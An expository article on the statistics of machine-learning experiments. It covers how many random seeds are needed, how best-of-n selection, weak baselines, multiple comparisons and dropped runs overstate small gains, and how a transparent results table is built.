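Verma uses reinforcement learning to train language models further, rewarding correct answers. He applies the same formula with a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. He concludes that most small gains reported in this field were measured with fewer seeds than the formula requires.

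One of his tables is less strict than his formula. In its caption, he calls a 5-point gain defensible with three seeds, but at his standard deviation, a comparison with three seeds per method would detect a true gain of that size only about 15% of the time.

Verma also points out that fewer seeds are needed when training varies less. A version of his model with four-bit weights had a standard deviation about a third that of the ordinary version, which cut one requirement from 56 seeds to about 7. Establishing such a ratio takes many runs, because if two methods vary equally and each has three seeds, one standard deviation will be at least three times the other about one time in five.

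In speech recognition, the number of seeds needed depends on the score used. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech model with six seeds and compared its word error rates across groups of speakers. Their main measure of unfairness in this calculation is the highest group error rate divided by the lowest. Detecting a difference of 0.5 in that ratio takes 3 seeds per system for gender, 5 for ethnicity and 94 for accent.

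All three numbers come from the same six training runs. A standard deviation estimated from six runs has a 95% interval of 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, so the count of 94 could be anywhere from about 37 to 560. Ginjala and colleagues say their counts are accurate only to an order of magnitude, and they interpret 94 as "more than anyone will train".

A larger test set would not have helped much with accents. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded theirs from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the interval from resampling the recordings became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. The models really did differ in how they treated accents. More varied training data did help on ethnicity. With 960 hours of speech instead of 460, the requirement fell from five seeds to one. (One seed is enough only if the standard deviation is already known.)

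This variation would not have shown up in ordinary accuracy. Across the six seeds, the word error rate differed by at most 0.04 points on recordings like the training data, but by 8.57 points on a collection of volunteers' recordings. A standard deviation measured on data like the training data can therefore be far too small for a claim about other kinds of data.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends, as a general rule, at least ten seeds and describes 30 as comfortable. When comparing two independent groups, ten runs per method give 80% power to detect a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, and 30 runs give the same power for a difference of about 0.7. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the standard deviation in points and the smallest difference that matters, which both vary too much between tasks for one number of runs to suit them all.

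The formula can fail when some runs do much worse than the rest. Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, trained networks to estimate the orientation of surfaces in computer-generated scenes, and searched for the scene on which each network did worst. Four of the five networks trained with their new method had worst errors between 19 and 28 degrees, but the fifth had a worst error of 44 degrees. Because of that network, the new method's lead over three of the four alternatives was not significant. When they repeated the comparison with 15 seeds, the average worst error was again 27 degrees, and the lead over all four was significant (p ≤ 0.002).

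Nugent and Deng checked whether five seeds had been too few by simulating new experiments. They scaled the original results so that the alternative's errors were 1.5 times as large, then drew from them at random. The test detected this difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen.

These percentages almost exactly match the chance of drawing few enough failed networks. The simulation treats one network in five as a failure, and the rank test that Nugent and Deng used can tolerate no failures among five seeds, at most two among ten and at most four among fifteen. The probabilities of staying within those limits are 33%, 68% and 84%. In the larger experiment, only two of the 15 networks had worst errors above 40 degrees. At that failure rate, five seeds would have about 49% power and ten about 86%. The number of seeds needed depends mainly on how often training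 fails, and five runs give only a very rough estimate of that rate.

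## How small gains get overstated, and the reporting that prevents it

A comparison with enough runs can still mislead, because researchers choose which runs, settings, data sets and scores to report. Any of these choices can give a method a lead of a few tenths of a point that would disappear in a fair comparison, and readers can rarely detect these choices from the finished table.

### The best of ten runs

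Suppose a researcher trains ten networks from different seeds and reports only the highest test score. If F(x) is the probability that one run scores x or less, the probability that all ten do is F(x)¹⁰, and the mean of that distribution is the expected best score. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) calculate in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* that if scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.539 above it. With a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the best of ten is on average 0.23 points above the mean, which is more than method B's original lead over method A. If the other method gets only one run and the two are equally good, the best of ten has a 10 in 11 chance of scoring higher.

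*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports that, across 2,047 data sets, choosing the best of 10 seeds raised the AUROC by 0.016 on average, and choosing the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. The ratio of these gains matches what a normal distribution predicts. The paper adds that the effect shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, and effectively vanishes by 5,000 examples. That seems too optimistic, because at this rate a gain of 0.016 at the median size of about 1,900 examples would still be about 0.010 at 5,000.

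Choosing the seed on separate validation data is legitimate and usually raises the test score much less. Bajgar and colleagues show that the expected gain in test score for the best of ten runs is ρ × σ × 1.539, where σ is the standard deviation of the test scores and ρ is their correlation with the validation scores. In their two experiments with fixed settings, the rank correlation was only 0.10 and 0.18. With a correlation of 0.10, the gain of 0.23 points shrinks to about 0.02. When the settings varied too, the correlation for one model rose to 0.83. That model's expected test accuracy increased from 61.3% with one run to 63.3% with the best of five, so readers need to know how many runs the researchers tried.

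People who deploy a model often train several and keep the best. For them, Bajgar and colleagues propose reporting the expected result of choosing the best of n runs, estimated from a larger number of runs, m. They rank the m runs from worst to best by validation score and take a weighted average of the test scores, in which the run in position j has weight (j/m)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/m)ⁿ. With ten runs and n = 5, the top run gets 41% of the weight. Unlike the best score, this estimate does not keep rising as the researcher trains more networks.

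A significance test doesn't protect against overstated gains if the researcher picks which seeds go into it, a practice that *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) calls "seed hacking". At the 5% level, about 50 in 1,000 comparisons of equally good methods should come out significant, but only if the seeds are chosen at random.

Selection can also be unintentional. Picard points out that competing teams with similar methods may collectively search for lucky seeds without knowing it. If ten teams each train once and only the highest score is published, readers see the best of ten runs. Picard advises authors to report the minimum and maximum along with the mean and standard deviation, but the extremes are useful only if authors also report the number of runs.

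Chen and Feng (2026), in *MedForge-RSI*, report a best result that fell sharply in repeat runs. They let a detector of faked medical scans improve itself over 20 rounds by writing notes and image-analysis tools, while its weights stayed fixed. The best of their 49 configurations scored 87.0% on the main test set, compared with 79.5% for the unmodified detector. Two more runs of that configuration, with new images to learn from, scored 76.5% and 74.5%, which brings the average to 79.3%. This average still overstates the configuration's performance, because it includes the high score that singled it out. The two new runs alone average 75.5%, which is below the unmodified detector's score.

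The detector from the best run kept its lead on 2,000 new images, scoring 85.4% against 76.5% for the unmodified detector, whereas lucky CIFAR-10 seeds lose their lead on new images. That run had produced a better detector, but the procedure did not do so reliably. Chen and Feng call another configuration a genuine improvement of 4.5 points, based on runs of 86.5% and 81.5%. The second run beats the unmodified detector by only four images out of 200, so more runs are needed to confirm this gain too.

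### How 85 papers used their seeds

In June 2021, Bethard searched the ACL Anthology, a collection of papers on language processing, for articles that mention both "random seed" and "neural network". He assigned each of the 85 relevant articles to one main use.

| Use of seeds | Articles | Bethard's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best model, for example on validation data | 12 | Safe |
| Building an ensemble | 13 | Safe |
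| Measuring how sensitive a model is to its seed | 12 | Safe |
| Using one fixed seed throughout | 24 | Risky |
| Comparing methods by varying only the seed | 24 | Risky |

The risky uses add up to 48 articles, or 56%. Bethard considers this a low estimate because articles that never mention seeds probably used only one.

He objects to comparing methods over seeds alone because the right design depends on the goal. Someone who wants to compare the best possible model of each architecture should tune the seed like any other setting, then resample the test set to compare the tuned models. Someone who wants to compare whole families of models should vary all the settings, including the seed.

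The advice about families agrees with Bouthillier and colleagues' measurements. Tuning the seed is harder to defend in general. It helps when training is unstable, as with BERT-large, but gains almost nothing for well-trained image classifiers. Resampling the test set also ignores the variation between runs. Bethard puts a comparison over several seeds in the same category as a single fixed seed, although the comparison is much more informative and can support a claim about two methods at the stated settings.

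### Baselines with less training or tuning

Researchers usually give a new method their full attention, but may take the baseline's score from an older paper. In *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018) examined results on a popular set of small regression tasks. They found that researchers in several papers had trained their new methods until the error stopped improving, but compared them with baselines trained for only 40 epochs. One of these baselines was Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps dropout switched on after training and averages several predictions.

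Mukhoti and colleagues trained dropout networks for 4,000 epochs and tuned two settings on validation data. The table gives the root mean squared error (lower is better) on four of their nine data sets. VMG and PBP-MV are two of the newer Bayesian methods.

| Data set | Dropout, 40 epochs | Dropout, 4,000 epochs and tuned | VMG | PBP-MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | 1.66 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
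| Yacht hydrodynamics | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Concrete strength | 5.23 | 4.82 | 4.89 | 5.08 |
| Protein structure | 4.36 | 4.27 | 4.13 | 3.94 |

VMG beat the 40-epoch baseline on seven of the nine data sets, but against the tuned baseline it led on two, trailed on four and tied on three at the printed precision. Some gains remained against the tuned baseline, such as PBP-MV's lead on protein structure, which is many times its standard error of 0.02.

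Weak baselines can influence what researchers work on. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) describes an earlier ranking on small benchmark tasks that put dropout second to last. It attributes a later decline in work on low-compute methods, such as dropout and deep ensembles, to the lack of other common benchmarks with well-tuned baselines.

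In recent re-evaluations, some advantages also shrank under equal conditions. BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, is meant to replace a deep ensemble while using less compute and memory. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares it with a single network, dropout and a deep ensemble, using the same architecture and 75 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. On heavily corrupted images, the deep ensemble had a calibration error of 0.206, compared with 0.323 for the single network. BatchEnsemble stayed close to the single network in accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images. It had matched a deep ensemble in Thuy and Benoit's test on industrial parts, but both methods were over 98% accurate there, which left little room for a difference.

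A gain may also depend on which other improvements the baseline lacks. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* tested a gate on the attention layers of a small language model. The gate lowered the plain model's loss by 0.019, about five times the standard deviation between runs. Across 16 combinations with other improvements, it raised the loss by an average of 0.0018, which is within the noise. The original gain was probably real, but the gate would not help a model that already has the other improvements.

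Deep ensembles are often under-tuned when used as baselines. According to *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025), researchers usually tune a single network and reuse its settings for every member, because tuning the ensemble directly would mean training all M members for each candidate setting. The best settings for one network may not be best for an average of several, so a competing method tuned on the score of its combined predictions has an advantage.

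Tuning every method equally takes a lot of computing. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compares 21 regression methods under 312 conditions. It tunes each method separately in each condition, 6,552 searches in all, and judges all candidates by the same score on held-out training data. In *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026) used less computing to compare 11 methods that predict how drug candidates behave in the body. They tried 32 configurations of a plain neural network and 32 of LightGBM, which builds decision trees, then reused the network's settings for all the neural uncertainty methods. This keeps the networks comparable but may disadvantage a method that works best with other settings.

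Tuning was also noisy in their data. A search using one validation split chose the same configuration as a search over five splits in only 19% of cases for LightGBM and 18% for the network (medians across data sets).

### More members, or just a better model?

A new method can outscore a baseline simply because its ensemble has more members. A ten-member ensemble would start 0.4 points ahead of a five-member baseline, based on Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ImageNet figures. Using equal sizes removes this advantage, but the ranking of methods may still change with ensemble size.

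A deep ensemble also has an advantage over any one of its members because it is more accurate. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues asked whether ensembles judge uncertainty better than a single, larger network of the same accuracy. They trained five copies of each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and of each of three on ImageNet, then combined four copies at a time into ensembles. They also used 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks and 78 existing ImageNet networks for comparison.

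Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had nearly the same Brier score, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of the test set. They measured how much each improved on a single ResNet-18, image by image. The improvements had a correlation of 0.81, about as high as one would expect between two ensembles of equal quality, so the ensemble and the wider network mostly helped on the same images.

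They then plotted performance on shifted data against performance on ordinary data. Ensembles fell on the same trend line as single networks for accuracy, log-likelihood and the Brier score, so an ensemble's gain on shifted images was about what its gain on ordinary images predicted. Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images, but this was explained by how unsure the single networks were. Among images on which the single networks were equally unsure, the members disagreed about as much on ordinary data as on shifted data.

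Abe and colleagues accept that an ensemble beats its own members, and they still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network. Training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy. But their result means that a paper claiming a special benefit from diversity needs to compare the ensemble with a single network of the same accuracy. A comparison with one small network cannot show whether the benefit comes from diversity or from higher accuracy.

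Their five ensembles per architecture are not independent replicates, because any two share three of their four members. For a simple average, this overlap would cut the variance between ensembles to a quarter of what it would be if they shared no members, so the standard deviation over the five would be half as large as it should be.

### Many comparisons and a few wins

A researcher who compares two methods on four data sets with five scores each makes 20 comparisons. If the methods performed equally well and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 64%. Scores from the same ensembles are correlated, which lowers this chance but leaves it well above 5%.

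Requiring results on several data sets gives only limited protection against overstated gains, because researchers can choose which data sets to report. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) shows that false reporting becomes easier as the number of available data sets grows. With 20 to choose from, a method that is no better than its rival has an 87% chance of leading on at least eight, and a paper could report only those eight, making the method appear to win every comparison.

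The choice of summary statistic can also overstate a gain. In Fredsgaard and colleagues' comparison on 22 data sets, LightGBM won the most data sets on both the main performance measure and the Brier score. But its rank on the main measure ranged from first to last, and an ensemble of ten dropout networks had the best average rank. A report could present either method as the best by choosing which of these statistics to quote.

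Fredsgaard and colleagues used Holm's procedure to correct for the number of comparisons. The procedure sorts k p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/k, the next below 0.05/(k − 1), and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm among the comparisons at 5% or less. Eleven methods form 55 pairs, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.0009. A sign-flip test would need at least 12 pairs of runs to get that low. After the correction, the leading ensemble was no longer distinguishable from the other four types on any of the three main scores.

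Each of their scores averages 250 results, from ten ways of grouping the molecules, five seeds and five test folds. The leader from a single seed and a single fold matched the leader from the full average in 37% of cases for the main performance measure, 20% for the Brier score and 39% for the quality of prediction intervals.

### Adding runs until ahead, and leaving runs out

If a researcher trains one pair of runs at a time and stops as soon as the new method has the higher average, she has a 75% chance of stopping by the fifth pair and an 82% chance by the tenth when the methods are equal. Testing for significance at each step reduces the problem but does not remove it. Five evenly spaced tests at the 5% level raise the false-alarm rate to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%, even when the standard deviation is known. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the same warning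 about automated research systems, which decide after every experiment whether to continue.

Fixing the number of runs in advance prevents researchers from overstating small gains. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) ruled out extra seeds, new data sets and changes to the main measures once the final experiments were under way, unless a technical error had invalidated an experiment. The paper reports several negative results.

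Leaving out bad runs changes the spread even more than the mean. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek-reasoning models have a mean score of 73.8 and a standard deviation of 4.4. Leaving out the one low score would raise the mean to 76.3 and reduce the standard deviation to 0.14, making an unreliable method look extremely stable.

Excluding a run is justified when a programming fault invalidates it, whatever its score. In early runs for *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, a faulty routine let a language model use information from the next word, which produced a very low loss. The paper rightly leaves the affected runs out of its final results. A run that simply trained badly belongs in the results, because anyone who uses the method may get one like it.

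### The rules of a shared benchmark

Shared benchmarks can prevent some of these problems by giving everyone the same tuned baselines. *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) provides code and results for 83 baselines, covering 19 methods and nine tasks, with at least five metrics per task. Every result comes from several seeds. The project's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, specifies ten runs and rounds results to about three significant digits. That rounding is sensible because, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the mean of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.05, so a second decimal place would be mostly noise.

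Nado and colleagues' tuning rules are most explicit for a task on diabetic eye disease. They ran 50 trials over a wide range of settings and 50 more over a narrower one. They then chose the settings with the best validation score in the second round and retrained on the training and validation data together. In *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, Nado and Tran (2021) said they had fully released the tuning results and trained networks only for this task, and that more would follow.

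Contributors of a new baseline must supply a script, set its defaults to the best settings found and add its scores to the results table. But the README does not set a common ensemble size, define what counts as one run of an ensemble, or require a standard deviation. According to the README, changing the number of processor cores can also matter a lot, because the batch size often depends on it. Someone who reruns a baseline on different hardware may therefore be testing a different training recipe.

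### A results table that readers can check

The original table compared one ensemble of method A with one of method B, and B's accuracy was 0.2 points higher. The table below uses the five ensembles per method from the significance tests and adds more invented figures for single networks and ensembles of three. Accuracies are in percent.

| M | R per method | A: mean (standard deviation) | B: mean (standard deviation) | B − A | 95% interval for B − A |
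|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 80.00 (0.30) | 80.10 (0.32) | 0.10 | −0.08 to 0.28 |
| 3 | 5 | 81.26 (0.25) | 81.48 (0.22) | 0.22 | −0.12 to 0.56 |
| **5 (main comparison)** | 5 | 81.52 (0.19) | 81.78 (0.13) | 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.51 |

The notes under such a table matter as much as the numbers:

- **What varied:** the initial weights, data order and augmentation. The training data, the 10,000 test images and all other settings stayed the same.
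- **Spread and interval:** standard deviations describe variation between replicates and divide by R − 1. Intervals come from Welch's t-test.
- **Reuse of networks:** the ensembles of three contain the first three members of each ensemble of five, so the rows are not independent.
- **Choices:** the researcher fixed R and the main comparison in advance, gave each method 30 tuning trials on validation data, and left out no runs.
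- **Data:** the predicted probabilities of all 50 networks for every test image are available to download.

B still leads, but the true difference on this test set could be anywhere from almost nothing to half a point. Producing the table took 50 training runs instead of ten, and its results support claims only about this training set and these test images.

Releasing the predictions lets other people calculate scores that the table leaves out, apply temperature scaling, or estimate the Brier score of an infinite ensemble. The predictions take little storage for a small task. Fifty networks classifying 10,000 images into ten classes produce five million numbers, or about 20 megabytes. ImageNet, with 50,000 validation images and 1,000 classes, would need about 200 megabytes per network.

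*Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (2022) also recommends publishing code and settings and reporting effect sizes along with their significance. A paper that ranks many methods can report how well the rankings from different seeds agree. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) does this for 14 methods and finds agreement of 0.82 to 0.99 between two seeds.

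### When repeated training is too expensive

One objection to requiring repeated runs is that nobody can train a large language model dozens of times. Bajgar and colleagues reply that they are mainly criticizing projects that have the resources for repeated runs but use them to get a better-looking score. They also advise researchers to work on architectures they have the resources to evaluate properly. That is reasonable for a university group choosing a topic, but it does not help someone whose question is about large models.

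**Reusing released models** avoids pretraining, the most expensive step. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) released the 25 copies of BERT that Knopov and Shvai analysed, along with 140 intermediate versions from five of the runs and a bootstrap method for analysing results across pretraining seeds. *PolyPythias* links to the separate models for each seed and to the shuffled data orders. A researcher can apply a new fine-tuning or uncertainty method to all of these models and see whether the gain holds across pretraining runs, but cannot test a change to pretraining and has to work with older and smaller models. Studies that reuse the same 25 models also share whatever is unusual about those models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies that use different ones.

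**Repeating the experiment at a smaller scale** is one way to test changes to pretraining. The main experiment in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* used 32 runs, each training a model with about 51.5 million active parameters on 300 million tokens (word fragments). This was enough to measure the noise and to find that the gate's benefit disappeared in combination with other changes. But results from small models are not guaranteed to hold for large ones. The paper warns that model size, tuning and training budget can change the ranking of optimisers. The standard deviation may also differ at a larger scale, so a small experiment cannot supply the error bar for a large one.

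**Repeating only part of the experiment** is a compromise. *RRSI* (2026) reports on an automated search for better harnesses, the software that gives a language model its tools and instructions. It resamples the test tasks to get an interval for the improvement over the original harness, then repeats the entire search once. The results of the two searches differed by 1.8 points on one set of tasks and by 0.6 points or less on the other eight. Two searches are too few to estimate the spread precisely, but a second search would probably have exposed a failure as large as the one in MedForge-RSI.

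When the number of runs is fixed, the choice between more seeds and more folds also matters. With five results, Fredsgaard and colleagues came closer to their full ranking by testing one seed on all five folds than by testing five seeds on one fold. They suggest small evaluations for screening methods and larger ones for claims of improvement. Screening this way saves computing, but a good method may be discarded after an unlucky run.

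A researcher who has run each method only once can still make a narrower claim without training more models. She can compare the two trained models by resampling the test examples, but she can't conclude that the training method caused the difference, which is usually what she set out to show.
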